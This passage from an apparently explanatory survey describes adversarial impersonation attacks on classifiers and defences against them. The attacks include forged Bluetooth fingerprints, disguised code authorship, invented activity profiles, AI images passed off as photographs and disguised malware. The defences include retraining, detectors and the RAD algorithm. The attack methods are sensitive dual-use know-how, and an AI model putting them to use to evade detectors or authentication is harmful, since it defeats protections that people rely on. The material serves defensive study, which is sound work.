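The forged signal had to carry a message of the attacker's choice that the receiver could decode. This requirement ruled out the obvious attack, which adds a small change to each sample of an ordinary signal to make the classifier attribute the signal to the target device. With ε = 0.25, this attack worked about 63% of the time for an attacker with full access, but the receiver got 14.63% of the bits wrong. If the errors were independent, a 100-bit message would almost never arrive intact. With ε = 0.05, the attack did only slightly better than guessing.

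The researchers' own method rebuilds the signal from scratch. The attacker records a transmission from the target device, and a neural network estimates eight flaws from it, such as the frequency error. The attacker then puts these values and the new message into the standard formula for a Bluetooth signal. The researchers trained the network without knowing the true flaws. They had it estimate the flaws in a recorded signal, rebuilt the signal from those estimates, and reduced the difference between the recorded and rebuilt signals. An optional last step makes changes of up to ε = 0.05 to fool a substitute classifier, without adding bit errors.

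They considered three levels of access. An attacker with full access has the victim's receiver and classifier, one with limited access has only the receiver, and one with no access has neither. The third attacker still knows a good deal, because they can record the devices with their own equipment.

When the researchers fed the forged signals directly into the classifier, the new method succeeded more than 97% of the time with 12 enrolled devices at every level of access. With all 31 devices and no access, it succeeded between 39.6% and 50.3% of the time, compared with about 3% for guessing. Larger groups are harder to attack this way because some devices have similar flaws, which also makes genuine devices harder to tell apart.

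The researchers then transmitted the signals through the air, from 1.5 to 7 metres away. The attacker's transmitter added its own flaws to the signals, and correcting for these raised the success rate by up to 20%, bringing it close to the result for direct injection. The success rate fell as the signal got weaker relative to the noise.

The victim's classifier had to assign every signal to one of the enrolled devices, so a system that can reject unfamiliar signals might do better against the attack. The attack was least successful against classifiers that used how quickly the signal's phase changes as a feature, and these were also the most accurate on genuine devices.

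### Source code and daily activity

In *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019) describe an attacker who wants a program to look like someone else's work. A malware author might do this to frame an innocent developer. The attacker can submit code to the classifier and see its score for each author, but doesn't know its training data, features or learning algorithm.

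Quiring and colleagues required the altered program to produce the same output as the original and to look like something a developer would write, so they did not allow junk code. They also wanted a harder test than forging spacing and layout, which formatting tools make trivial, so they ruled out those changes too.

The attack program rewrites code in small steps, for example by replacing a "for" loop with an equivalent "while" loop. A search procedure tries different sequences of changes and uses the classifier's scores to decide which to pursue. In some tests, the attacker also had two files written by the target and could copy habits such as variable names from them.

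The researchers used code by 204 programmers from a Google programming competition and attacked two classifiers. When the attacker needed the code to be attributed to any wrong author, accuracy fell from over 88% to 1%. When the attacker wanted it attributed to a particular programmer, 77% to 81% of the other developers could impersonate that programmer, on average. The 81.3% that Garcia-Ceja and colleagues cite is at the upper end of this range. It is the share of developers who could carry out the impersonation, not the share of altered programs that succeeded. The 15 participants in a study found it hard to tell the altered code from unmodified code.

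The activity profiles had to meet far weaker requirements. The attacker submitted the 24 hourly values directly to the classifier, so nobody had to wear a watch or move in a way that would produce them. If the system accepted data only from a trusted watch, the attacker would have to fake a whole day of movement.

Garcia-Ceja and colleagues also set no tight limit on the number of queries. Their strongest attack averaged 1,019 rounds with 50 candidate profiles in each, or about 51,000 queries per target. Even the weakest, which succeeded for 42 of the 55 people, used about 8,400. A genuine user produces one profile a day, so at that rate the weakest attack would take 23 years.

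The strongest attack failed for three people, and the researchers first suspected that these people had unusual daily patterns. When the researchers doubled the number of candidates per round and allowed more rounds, the attack succeeded for all three. If the number of attempts had stayed fixed, these people would have looked resistant to impersonation only because the search stopped too early.

Without the confidence scores, the attack succeeded for only 1 person in 55, the same as guessing, even after the maximum 1,500 rounds. Hiding the scores protects less if the attacker can train a similar classifier. The researchers tried their 52 successful profiles on other types of classifier trained on the same data. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each profile the label of the most similar training example, accepted 96% of them, while a neural network accepted 23%.

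### Generated images passed off as photographs

People who spread fake news or run fraudulent accounts may want to pass off an AI-generated image as a photograph, which is a form of mimicry. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) attacked three systems designed to detect such images without a trained classifier.

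Many image generators include an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code (E) and then rebuilds the image from it (D). An autoencoder usually rebuilds images from its own generator more accurately than it rebuilds photographs. The detection systems therefore measure d(x, D(E(x))), the visual difference between an image x and its rebuilt version. A small difference suggests that the image is generated.

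The attacker makes small changes to a generated image so that the autoencoder rebuilds it badly. One version increases the visual difference directly. The other pushes the compressed code as far as possible from the original code, which also makes the image harder to rebuild. In both versions, the altered image must still look like the original.

The attacker doesn't need to query the system and often already has its most important part, the autoencoder. Someone who makes an image with an open-source generator has that generator's autoencoder, which is also the one most likely to recognise the image. For images from Midjourney, a commercial service, the researchers used the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2, an open model that earlier work had found effective at recognising them. They warn that the attack may be weaker when the generator is proprietary.

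Demchenko and colleagues tested 300 generated images and 100 photographs. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a system rates a randomly chosen generated image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen photograph. A perfect system scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. All three detection systems fell to 0.5 or below when colour values changed by at most 3 or 4 steps out of 255 (ε = 3/255 or 4/255).

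The attack still worked when the attacker and the defender used different autoencoders. Mild image compression reduced its effect slightly, but stronger compression itself made the systems less accurate. It is less certain that the changes would go unnoticed by people, because the researchers judged visibility with computed similarity measures. By those measures, the more effective version of the attack was also more visible.

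These systems have no classifier to retrain, so a defender can't apply adversarial retraining to them directly. One alternative is to add a measurement that the attacker did not plan for. In a test on 100 Midjourney images, adding a score from the generator's denoising network restored some of the lost accuracy, mainly against the version of the attack that alters the code. The attacker had not optimised the images against this score, so an attacker who knew about it might do better.

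### The attackers compared

The success rates below measure different things at different thresholds, so they don't show which attack is strongest.

| Attack | Taken for | Can change | Must still work | Knows or has | Attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, projected light: Nguyen and colleagues | A chosen person | Light on their own face | Software finds a face | An open model, a photograph of the target, the lighting | About 30 seconds of images | 23 and 21 of 25 on open models, 15 of 25 on a commercial one |
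| Faces, reconstructed: Kim and colleagues | An enrolled person | The whole submitted image | Software finds a face | Similarity scores, a substitute model | 100 scored queries per target | 92.8% at threshold 99 |
| Radio: *Replicating the Signature* | A chosen device | The whole signal | Receiver decodes the message | Recordings of the devices | No queries needed | Over 97% with 12 devices, 39.6–50.3% with 31 |
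| Source code: Quiring and colleagues | A chosen programmer | Wording and structure, but not layout | Same output, plausible code | Scores for each author, sometimes two files by the target | Repeated queries | 77–81% of other developers |
| Daily activity: Garcia-Ceja and colleagues | A chosen wearer | All 24 hourly values | Values stay between 0 and 1 | Confidence scores, input format | About 51,000 queries per target | 94.5% |
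| Generated images: Demchenko and colleagues | A photograph | Each colour value, by 3 or 4 steps out of 255 | Image looks the same | An autoencoder, usually the generator's own | No queries needed | Detection no better than guessing |

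## Generating and labelling the adversarial samples

After describing the attacker, a defender can simulate the attack to generate adversarial samples in bulk. Each sample needs a label before it enters the training set. Retraining on samples that no attacker could make may teach the classifier nothing useful, and retraining on realistic samples with wrong labels can make it worse.

### One gradient-sign step

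The quickest method changes every feature once, by the same amount. Suppose a classifier takes two features, a and b, computes the score 2a − b − 1, and accepts the input if the score is positive. An input at (0.4, 0.3) scores 0.8 − 0.3 − 1 = −0.5, so the classifier rejects it.

The gradient of this score is (2, −1), because the score rises by 2 for each unit of a and falls by 1 for each unit of b. The attacker uses only the signs of the gradient, raising a by 0.2 and lowering b by 0.2. This moves the input to (0.6, 0.1), which scores 1.2 − 0.1 − 1 = 0.1, so the classifier now accepts it.

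The step raised the score by 0.2 × (2 + 1) = 0.6. The attacker needed a rise of just over 0.5, so any step above 0.5/3, or about 0.17, would have worked.

For a neural network, a computer calculates the gradient of the loss L from the targeted objective, and the attacker submits

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_target))

Here, ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Subtracting the step lowers the loss for the chosen class. A dodger instead uses the loss for the true class and adds the step. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) gives the dodger's version, which most papers call the fast gradient sign method.

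### Repeated steps within the budget

A single large step uses only the gradient at the starting point. That is enough for the two-feature classifier, whose gradient is the same everywhere, but a neural network's gradient changes as the input moves. Suppose a classifier accepts only inputs whose value of a is between 0.5 and 0.6. An attacker who starts at 0.4 and takes one step of 0.25 lands at 0.65 and misses that range, but one who takes three steps of 0.05 reaches 0.55.

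The repeated method therefore recalculates the gradient after every small step α:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ − α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₙ, y_target)))

If a feature is more than ε from its original value, "Clip" moves it back to that limit. In the first example, with α = 0.05 and ε = 0.2, four steps take the input to (0.6, 0.1). A fifth step would take it to (0.65, 0.05), but clipping returns it to (0.6, 0.1).

Metzen and colleagues used ten steps, each changing any colour value by at most 1 out of 255. They also used a version for straight-line distance, which moves along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and pulls the result back whenever it is more than ε from the original. This return to the permitted set is called projection, and the best-known attack that uses it is projected gradient descent.

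### The Carlini-Wagner objective

The gradient-sign methods fix a budget and look for the most effective change within it. Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for a small change that makes the classifier choose the target class by a set margin. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, write the problem as

min over δ of ‖δ‖² + max(gₒ − gₜ, −κ)

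Here gₜ is the classifier's raw output for the target class, before it converts its outputs into probabilities, and gₒ is the highest raw output for any other class. The first term is the squared straight-line distance from the original. The second term falls as gₜ rises relative to gₒ, until gₜ exceeds gₒ by κ. Beyond that, increasing the gap doesn't lower the second term any further and only adds distance.

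In the two-feature classifier, a higher-scoring imitation has to be further from the original. Let the classifier's raw output for "accept" be the score and its raw output for "reject" be 0. With κ = 0.1, the best imitation is (0.64, 0.18), which scores 0.1 and is 0.27 from the original. The gradient-sign step reached the same score at a distance of 0.28, because it changed b as much as a, although b affects the score half as much. Raising κ to 0.3 moves the best imitation to (0.72, 0.14), which is 0.36 from the original.

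Moving an imitation further past the boundary can be useful, because those that barely cross one classifier's boundary often fail on another. This happened with celebrity photographs that an algorithm stopped altering as soon as they fooled VGG-Face. Retraining also moves the boundary, so a defender who trains only on barely successful imitations may underestimate the threat from those that the classifier accepts with more confidence.

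Ozbulak and colleagues explain why it is hard to produce confident imitations with attacks based on the usual loss. If the classifier gives the target class a probability p, the loss is −ln p, and its slope with respect to the target's raw output is p − 1. At p = 0.5 the slope is −0.5, but at p = 0.9999 it is only −0.0001. Using only the sign of the gradient keeps the steps at full size until the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Carlini and Wagner's attack uses the raw outputs directly and doesn't have this limit.

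The gradient-sign attack also has a reputation for speed. Ozbulak and colleagues tested this by making 1,000 imitations with each type of loss on ResNet-50, a network that recognises objects in photographs. When they multiplied every gradient by the same constant, the sign version needed the fewest steps to change the network's answer, averaging 80 against 126 for the Carlini-Wagner loss, but its steps were much larger. When they made all steps equal in size, the sign version needed the most, averaging 116 against 95 for the Carlini-Wagner loss and 55 for the plain gradient of the usual loss. The time per step hardly differed between versions. The researchers attribute the slowness of the full Carlini-Wagner attack to its long search for the most effective change.

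### Samples that match no real object

All these methods produce a list of feature values. If the features are the pixels of an image file, the list is the image itself. But a program may compute the features from something else, such as an app or a day of movement, and then there may be no real object with the features the attack found.

Suppose that, in the two-feature example, a is a watch wearer's average activity between noon and midnight and b is the average over all 24 hours. Activity can't be negative, so b must be at least half of a. The original input (0.4, 0.3) satisfies this rule, but the imitation (0.6, 0.1) does not, because an average of 0.6 from noon to midnight makes the day's average at least 0.3. The attacker's best possible day within the same budget is (0.6, 0.3), which scores −0.1, so the classifier rejects it. No real day could exploit the apparent weakness that the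 gradient-sign step found, so retraining on the impossible sample would move the boundary without any benefit.

A program φ turns a real object e into features x = φ(e). An attack in feature space changes x to x′, and the attacker must then find a working object e′ with φ(e′) = x′, which may not exist. Researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. An attack in problem space avoids this problem by changing the object first and then computing its features.

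*Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (Berger, Dvir and colleagues, 2022) measured how much this matters when a defender retrains. The researchers trained three malware classifiers on about 60,000 harmless Android apps and 4,300 malicious ones. Drebin records which permissions, commands and other components an app contains, and separates harmless apps from malicious ones with a linear boundary. Drebin-DNN uses the same features with a neural network. MaMaDroid records how often one group of commands leads to another, and classifies apps with a random forest.

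The researchers used six attacks to alter real apps. Against the two Drebin classifiers, they encrypted the text strings in an app's code, encoded suspicious commands and addresses to hide them, or rewrote all or some of the permission requests in a form the classifier didn't recognise. Against MaMaDroid, they moved pieces of code to other parts of the app, either at random or guided by statistics from the attacker's own samples.

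Two further attacks changed only the features. Coordinate Greedy searches for changes that lower f(x′) + λ‖x′ − x‖², where f is the suspicion score and λ sets the penalty for moving the changed sample x′ away from the original x. Salt & Pepper sets randomly chosen features to their lowest or highest value until the classifier makes a mistake. Neither checks whether a real app could have the resulting features. Changing the feature for a GPS sensor from 1 to 0, for example, doesn't remove the code that uses the sensor.

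The researchers retrained each classifier in repeated rounds on altered versions of 40 malicious apps, then tested it on 100 others. The table shows the percentage of altered apps that each classifier version detected.

| Classifier | Change made to the real test apps | Original | Retrained on the same change | Retrained on Coordinate Greedy | Retrained on Salt & Pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
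| Drebin | Commands hidden | 65 | 90 | 80 | 69 |
| Drebin | Strings encrypted | 80 | 92 | 78 | 85 |
| Drebin | All permissions hidden | 42 | 88 | 53 | 55 |
| Drebin | Some permissions hidden | 47 | 84 | 59 | 53 |
| Drebin-DNN | Commands hidden | 77 | 80 | 74 | 78 |
| Drebin-DNN | Strings encrypted | 84 | 84 | 84 | 83 |
| Drebin-DNN | All permissions hidden | 61 | 88 | 50 | 62 |
| Drebin-DNN | Some permissions hidden | 59 | 81 | 51 | 63 |
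| MaMaDroid | Code moved at random | 0 | 77 | 0 | 0 |
| MaMaDroid | Code moved using statistics | 0 | 96 | 0 | 0 |

The gap was widest for MaMaDroid. After retraining on real altered apps, it caught 96% of apps whose code had been moved using statistics, but it caught none after retraining on samples from either feature-space attack. Moving code shifts value from some features to others in a pattern that depends on the app, and neither feature-space attack produced a similar pattern. Encrypting strings made little difference to any version, probably because Drebin ignores many of the strings.

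Feature-space retraining sometimes made detection worse. Drebin-DNN's detection of apps with all permissions hidden fell from 61% to 50% after retraining on Coordinate Greedy. Differences of a few points mean little, because each percentage comes from only 100 apps and the paper gives both 84% and 88% for one combination. Retraining did not noticeably change how well any classifier handled unaltered apps.

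The comparison favours the classifiers retrained on real apps, because Berger and colleagues tested each one on the same change used to retrain it. A defender rarely knows the attacker's method so exactly. When the researchers tested every retrained classifier against the other changes, the advantage was less consistent. Retraining Drebin on hidden commands raised its detection of apps with all permissions hidden from 42% to 75%, well above either feature-space method, but retraining it on encrypted strings raised detection only to 51%, slightly below both.

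With Drebin-DNN, retraining on either hidden commands or encrypted strings lowered detection by 7 points for apps with all permissions hidden. Retraining on hidden permissions improved detection for every change tested, though by only 2 points for encrypted strings. For MaMaDroid, it made no difference which way of moving code the defender trained on.

A real altered app is therefore most useful for training if it changes the features that the next attacker will change. The hidden-commands attack may have helped Drebin against hidden permissions because it writes the encoded commands into the manifest, which also lists an app's permissions. The study does not show that every feature-space method is useless. A method that preserved the links between features, as the rule about b and a does for the watch, might come closer to real attacks.

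### Keeping the true class

The simplest label for an adversarial sample is its true class. The retrained classifier can then still give a useful answer, so this labelling suits systems that must keep working under attack. It also suits samples that the defender makes from originals whose class is known.

When a sample comes from a real attack, its original image may be unknown, and so may its correct label. Thakur, Ding and Li (2020), in *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, suggest finding the label with the k-nearest-neighbours method, which chooses it using the labels of the k genuine images closest to the sample in straight-line distance. This works because most attacks keep the altered image close to its original, and it doesn't depend on a neural network that the image may also fool.

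This method can fail for imitations the attacker builds from scratch. If an invented activity profile lies closest to the target's genuine days, nearest-neighbour labelling will assign it to the target, which is the mistake the attacker wants. A defender should not assign such a profile to any class, because it has no true class.

Thakur and colleagues tested retraining with true labels on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their first attack used a neural network to produce a single pattern to add to any photograph. The pattern fooled the original classifier 82% of the time. Retraining on 50,000 genuine images and 50,000 altered ones reduced that rate to 13%. Using only 9,000 altered images reduced it to 26%, while accuracy on genuine images dropped from 92.4% to 90.5%.

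Two other attacks, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, gave a different result. DeepFool repeatedly estimates where the nearest boundary lies and moves the image across it. After retraining, the classifier correctly labelled about 90% of the altered test images from each attack. But when the researchers ran the attacks again on the retrained classifier, both fooled it 99% of the time. The classifier had learned to recognise the old samples, but the attacks used its new gradients to make others.

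### Giving imitations a class of their own

With extra-class labelling, the classifier has one more possible answer, "adversarial". Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, proposed this for a classifier with N ordinary classes. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the genuine samples.
2. Use an attack on that classifier to make adversarial samples from the training data.
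3. Label all of these N + 1 and add them to the genuine samples.
4. Train a new classifier on the combined set.

This suits a system that should refuse suspicious inputs or pass them to a person. A bank that checks faces needs to know that someone is attempting an attack, but has little use for the attacker's correct name if the attacker is not a customer. It also suits imitations without a true class, such as the invented activity profiles. The drawback is that the classifier no longer identifies the input's true class.

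Grosse and colleagues argue that adversarial samples must differ statistically from the training data, since a classifier that had learned the training data would otherwise classify them correctly. In support, they showed that a statistical test distinguished batches of adversarial samples from genuine ones, often with only 50 samples. They added the extra class because the test can't identify individual adversarial samples.

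Their argument shows only that samples from a given attack differ from the training data. Samples from another attack can differ in another way, so a classifier that has learned to detect the first difference may miss the second.

The researchers tested the classifier with the extra class on handwritten digits, Android malware and medical data. It caught more than 80% of adversarial samples on two of the three. It caught few on the other, but an attacker had to make changes more than twice as large to succeed. When the classifier did not flag a lightly altered sample, it often still assigned the correct original class.

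An attacker can produce images that look like random noise but that a neural network still classifies confidently. Thakur and colleagues call these fooling images and recommend putting them in a new class, because they resemble no genuine class. If the nearest genuine image is too far away, the defender assigns the new class instead of the neighbours' label. The defender can also create several new classes if the noise images form distinct groups. It makes sense to keep these images apart from altered photographs, which still have a correct label.

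### Training a separate detector

A defender can also leave the classifier alone and train a detector to check its inputs. The detector needs only two labels, genuine and adversarial. A detector suits a defender who can't retrain the classifier, perhaps because another company supplies it, or who doesn't want to risk its accuracy on genuine samples. The detector adds computation for every input, and its false alarms block genuine samples.

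The simplest detector takes the same inputs as the classifier. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes how Gong and colleagues generated adversarial samples against a trained classifier, mixed them with the original training data, and trained a separate network to tell the two apart. IBM's open-source *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) includes a detector of this kind, which uses the label 1 for adversarial samples and 0 for genuine ones.

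A neural network processes an image in layers, and Metzen and colleagues attached their detector to the output of one of the classifier's inner layers. They first trained the classifier as usual and made one adversarial version of each training image, which gave equal numbers of genuine and adversarial samples. They then froze the classifier's parameters and trained only the detector, so the classifier's answers on genuine images stayed the same, with an accuracy of 91.3% on CIFAR-10.

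The defender has to choose which layer to read. Metzen and colleagues used a later layer for DeepFool than for the gradient-sign attacks. According to *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey of the field, the best layer varies with the attack, precision depends on the attack's settings, and no single detector works in every case. A defender who expects several kinds of attack may therefore need several detectors. However, Metzen and colleagues found that their detectors also caught attacks similar to, or weaker than, the one used in training.

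They also prepared the detector for an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker tries to fool both networks, so the researchers replaced the classifier's loss with

(1 − σ) · L_classifier + σ · L_detector

The first loss grows as the classifier's prediction moves away from the true class, and the second grows with the detector's confidence that the image is genuine. The attacker maximises their total, with the weight σ setting how much emphasis goes on fooling the detector. During training, the researchers altered each image with a probability of one half, chose σ at random, and generated new samples against the current detector, so it kept training on new attempts to evade it.

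*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reports that two defences trained only on untargeted adversarial samples, the extra class of Grosse and colleagues and the separate detector of Gong and colleagues, also recognised targeted ones. A defender may therefore not need a separate training set for every person an attacker might impersonate. However, attackers who design samples to evade such defences can still succeed.

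Detectors can need a lot of training data. Ozbulak and colleagues made 200,000 adversarial photographs, 50,000 for each of four types of loss, and trained five networks of different sizes to separate them from genuine photographs. The largest, ResNet-152, recognised 97% of the adversarial photographs and 99% of the genuine ones. AlexNet, a much simpler network, recognised 64% and 81%. The results were inconsistent with fewer samples.

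The largest network wrongly flags 1% of genuine photographs, so despite its high accuracy, most of its alerts would be false if adversarial photographs were rare. The researchers also made all the adversarial photographs against ResNet-50 and did not try to evade the detectors. Gradient-sign samples were among the easiest to recognise, so testing a detector only on those may overstate its performance.

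### Retraining and a detector compared

In *Shapes are not enough*, Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on the same data. They studied neural networks that sort simulated particle collisions, and used an attack to estimate how badly, in the worst case, small errors in a simulation could mislead a network without showing up in the usual checks.

Their attack limits how much the dataset changes as a whole, rather than how much each collision changes, so that the distribution of each feature and the correlations between features stay nearly the same. This is another way to keep samples realistic, although it does not guarantee that each altered collision is physically possible.

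One task was to use 30 features to separate collisions that produced a Higgs boson from those that didn't. The researchers trained ten networks with the same design and data but different random starting values. They made adversarial samples against each network and tested them on the others. This represents a grey-box attacker, who knows the design and the data but not the parameters. On average, about 70% of the samples changed the tested network's answer. This figure is slightly too high for a grey-box attack because it also includes samples made against the tested network itself.

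The researchers retrained the network on correctly labelled adversarial samples, which they added over ten rounds. The share of samples that fooled the network fell to about 20% on average, or 15% if they picked the best round for each network. The other defence used a separately trained detector, and the researchers removed every adversarial sample it detected. Only about 5% to 8% of the samples got past the detector and fooled the network.

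The researchers made the test samples to attack the original classifiers, without taking the detector's output into account. The 5% to 8% therefore applies to an attacker who is unaware of the defence, as does the 15% to 20% for retraining. The comparison is fair in that respect, but neither figure measures how well the defence would hold against an attacker who knew about it.

The comparison also leaves out the detector's false alarms. On the researchers' other task, with two kinds of particle jets, the detector rejected about 20% of genuine collisions at strict settings. It flagged some genuine collisions in several of the ten runs, more often than chance would explain. However, a detector trained only on simulated collisions accepted real ones about as often as simulated ones.

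A simpler example in the same paper shows why false alarms are hard to avoid. One class formed a cluster in the centre of a two-dimensional plot, and the other formed a ring around it. The attack moved points from the ring into the centre, where many became indistinguishable from genuine points. With only two features, the detector had little other information to separate them. It caught 56.8% of adversarial points and reduced the attack's success rate from 35.4% to 15.3%, but it also flagged 21.2% of genuine points.

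Bechtle and colleagues labelled adversarial samples 0 and genuine ones 1, whereas Metzen and colleagues and the IBM toolbox do the reverse. A defender who combines such datasets without checking which coding each uses would train the detector on the wrong label for every sample from one of them.

### The same samples with the wrong labels

Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, show how much damage wrong labels can do. They used five existing tools to disguise Windows malware and collected 44,347 altered files from malware grouped by family and 33,596 from malware grouped by type, such as spyware. They then added some of the altered files to the training data of a decision-tree classifier and varied the share labelled "harmless".

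The experiment simulates a common way of collecting training data, in which another classifier supplies the labels. If the disguised files also fool that classifier, they enter the training set labelled as harmless. When all the labels are correct, the same procedure is ordinary adversarial retraining.

On the family dataset, 26.1% of altered files evaded the classifier before the researchers added mislabelled files to its training data. When mislabelled files made up 0.5% of that data, 92.8% of altered files evaded it. The altered files probably share traces of the tools that made them, and the classifier can learn to treat those traces as a sign of a harmless file.

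Adding the files with correct labels, by contrast, generally lowered the evasion rate. On the family dataset, retraining still helped when 10% of the added files had the wrong label, but did harm at 20%. On the type dataset, where 72.9% of altered files evaded the original classifier, retraining still helped at 20% and in some cases at 30%.

These thresholds may not apply to other datasets. The family dataset contained many similar files, and a classifier trained on it found only 27.5% of the malware in the type dataset. The researchers also did not check whether the altered files still ran. A file that no longer runs is harmless, so even the label "malicious" may be wrong for some of them.

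The poisoning barely affected the usual measures. Košťál and Jureček tracked the F1 score, which combines the share of malware the classifier catches with the share of its alerts that are correct. A perfect classifier scores 1. On unaltered files from the family dataset, the score was 0.996 both before and after the poisoning, although the share of altered files that evaded the classifier had risen from about a quarter to more than nine in ten. To notice the change, a defender has to set aside some altered files with reliable labels and test every retrained classifier on them.

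## Running the retraining loop and checking genuine samples

After a defender retrains a classifier on a batch of labelled imitations, the attacker can look for new imitations that fool the retrained classifier. The obvious response is to repeat the procedure. *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016) turns this repetition into an algorithm called RAD ("retraining with adversarial examples"), with a stopping rule and a proven guarantee about the result. RAD changes only the training data, so it works with any learning algorithm. Each round can move the decision boundary closer to the genuine samples, so the defender also has to check that the classifier still labels them correctly.

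### RAD step by step

RAD starts with a training set of harmless and malicious samples. It also needs a simulated attack, which Li and colleagues call an oracle. The oracle takes the current classifier, with parameters θ, and a malicious sample xᵢ, and returns O(θ, xᵢ), the imitation that an attacker would submit in place of xᵢ. If no worthwhile change would get the sample accepted, the oracle returns xᵢ unaltered.

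1. Create an empty list Nᵢ for each malicious sample.
2. Train the classifier on the original data plus everything in the lists.
3. Run the oracle on every malicious sample, using the classifier from step 2.
4. If an imitation is new, add it to that sample's list with the label "malicious".
5. If step 4 added anything, go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop and keep the classifier.

The oracle always starts from the original sample rather than an earlier imitation, so each imitation stays within what the attacker could do in one attack. Old imitations remain in the lists, so losing the protection against them in a later round would raise the training loss.

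### A worked example

Suppose a detector gives three harmless files scores of 0, 1 and 2, and three malicious files scores of 5, 6 and 7. Training puts the threshold halfway between the highest harmless score and the lowest malicious one, at 3.5, and the detector flags anything above it.

An attacker who can lower a score by 2 can turn the malicious file scoring 5 into an imitation scoring 3, which the detector accepts. The attacker can only lower the other two malicious files to 4 and 5, so the detector still flags them. RAD adds the imitation to the malicious training data, and retraining moves the threshold to 2.5, halfway between 2 and 3. The attacker can no longer get any malicious file below the threshold, so RAD stops after one round of retraining.

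All three harmless files are still classified correctly, but the highest-scoring one is now only 0.5 below the threshold, compared with 1.5 before retraining. A new harmless file with a score of 2.7 would have passed before but would now cause a false alarm. The detector makes no mistakes on the training data, so to see this problem the defender needs to test it on genuine samples that weren't used in training.

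If the attacker can lower a score by 3.2, the file at 5 becomes an imitation at 1.8, below the genuine file at 2. The threshold must be below 1.8 to flag the imitation but at least 2 to accept the genuine file, so the detector can't do both. In this example, retraining can stop the attack without a false alarm only if the attacker can lower a score by less than 3, the width of the gap between the classes.

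### Why the final training loss limits the risk

The defender wants a classifier that does well after attackers have responded to it. Li and colleagues measure this with the adversarial risk, which adds up the loss on each harmless sample as it is and on each malicious sample after the attack:

R(θ) = Σ_harmless L(θ, xᵢ, harmless) + Σ_malicious L(θ, O(θ, xᵢ), malicious)

Their version also includes a penalty for large parameters, which appears on both sides of the argument and doesn't affect it. Minimising R directly is hard because every change to θ also changes the imitations. RAD instead minimises an ordinary training loss T over the harmless samples, the original malicious samples and all the imitations in the lists.

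Let θ* be the classifier that RAD returns. The proof has three steps:

1. RAD stopped because the oracle found nothing new. The best imitation of every malicious sample against θ* is therefore already in the training data, and T(θ*) includes the loss on it.
2. T(θ*) also includes the losses on other samples, such as imitations from earlier rounds. Losses are never negative, so leaving these out can only make the total smaller. What remains is R(θ*), so R(θ*) ≤ T(θ*).
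3. The lowest risk that any classifier can achieve is at most the risk of this one, so min R ≤ R(θ*) ≤ T(θ*).

Li and colleagues state the result for the lowest achievable risk. The middle term is more useful in practice because it concerns the classifier the defender actually has. If that classifier's final training loss is low, its risk on the training samples under the simulated attack is at least as low.

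A bound can be correct even when the result is unwelcome. Suppose the loss counts mistakes and the attacker in the example can lower scores by 3.2. RAD can end with a threshold of 2.4 and one mistake in the training data, the imitation at 1.8. The proof then correctly guarantees at most one mistake under attack, and no threshold can do better here.

### What the proof needs

The simulated attack has to be at least as strong as the real one. In the example, a defender who assumes a reach of 2 gets a threshold of 2.5 and a training loss of zero. But a real attacker with a reach of 2.6 turns the file at 5 into an imitation at 2.4, which falls below the threshold, so the classifier accepts it.

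For many classifiers, no fast method of finding the attacker's best imitation is known. Li and colleagues therefore used the Coordinate Greedy search described earlier, which improves one randomly chosen feature at a time. Starting the search from several random points makes it less likely to miss the best imitation. They also worked out how much a miss can matter. With B malicious samples and a probability q of missing the best imitation of any one of them, the bound on the number of mistakes grows by

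Bq + ½(√(ln²p − 8Bq ln p) − ln p)

and holds with probability at least 1 − p. For example, with 1,000 malicious samples, a 1% chance of a miss and p = 0.05, the defender has to allow for about 19 more mistakes. This correction covers a search that sometimes fails to find the best permitted change. It doesn't help if the real attacker can make changes that the defender never considered.

The added samples must also stay in the training data at full weight. Training on many more imitations than the classifier will meet in use increases false alarms, so a defender may want to remove some of them, or give them less weight, to restore the original balance between harmless and malicious samples. But if the defender in the example deletes the imitation at 3 and retrains, the threshold returns to 3.5 and the attack works again, even though the training loss is again zero. A defender can still reweight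 the samples, but then has to rely on tests instead of the proof.

Finally, the proof covers the classifier only if RAD stops by itself. It always does if there are only finitely many possible inputs, and Li and colleagues found that 5 to 20 rounds were enough in practice. A defender who cuts the loop short may still have a good classifier.

### The spam and digit experiments

Li and colleagues used emails from the energy company Enron to compare RAD with a method that minimises adversarial risk directly. The direct method can handle only 10 to 30 features. With 30 yes-or-no features, RAD was nearly as accurate and much faster.

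The next experiments used 2,000 word frequencies from the emails and the 784 pixels of each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They tested logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a neural network with three hidden layers. Before retraining, all three did badly when the attacker faced little penalty for making changes, particularly on spam. After retraining, accuracy stayed high almost regardless of the penalty. On unaltered test data, the retrained classifiers were never significantly worse than the originals and sometimes did better.

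In a digit test closer to impersonation, the attacker tried to pass off 1s and 4s as 2s or 7s, and the retrained classifiers were almost always right. Li and colleagues also replaced the search with a model of human behaviour, based on an experiment in which people altered ten spam and phishing emails to get past a filter. They were much less successful than the automated attack. Retraining on the model's imitations of their edits helped the filter catch the emails people had actually written.

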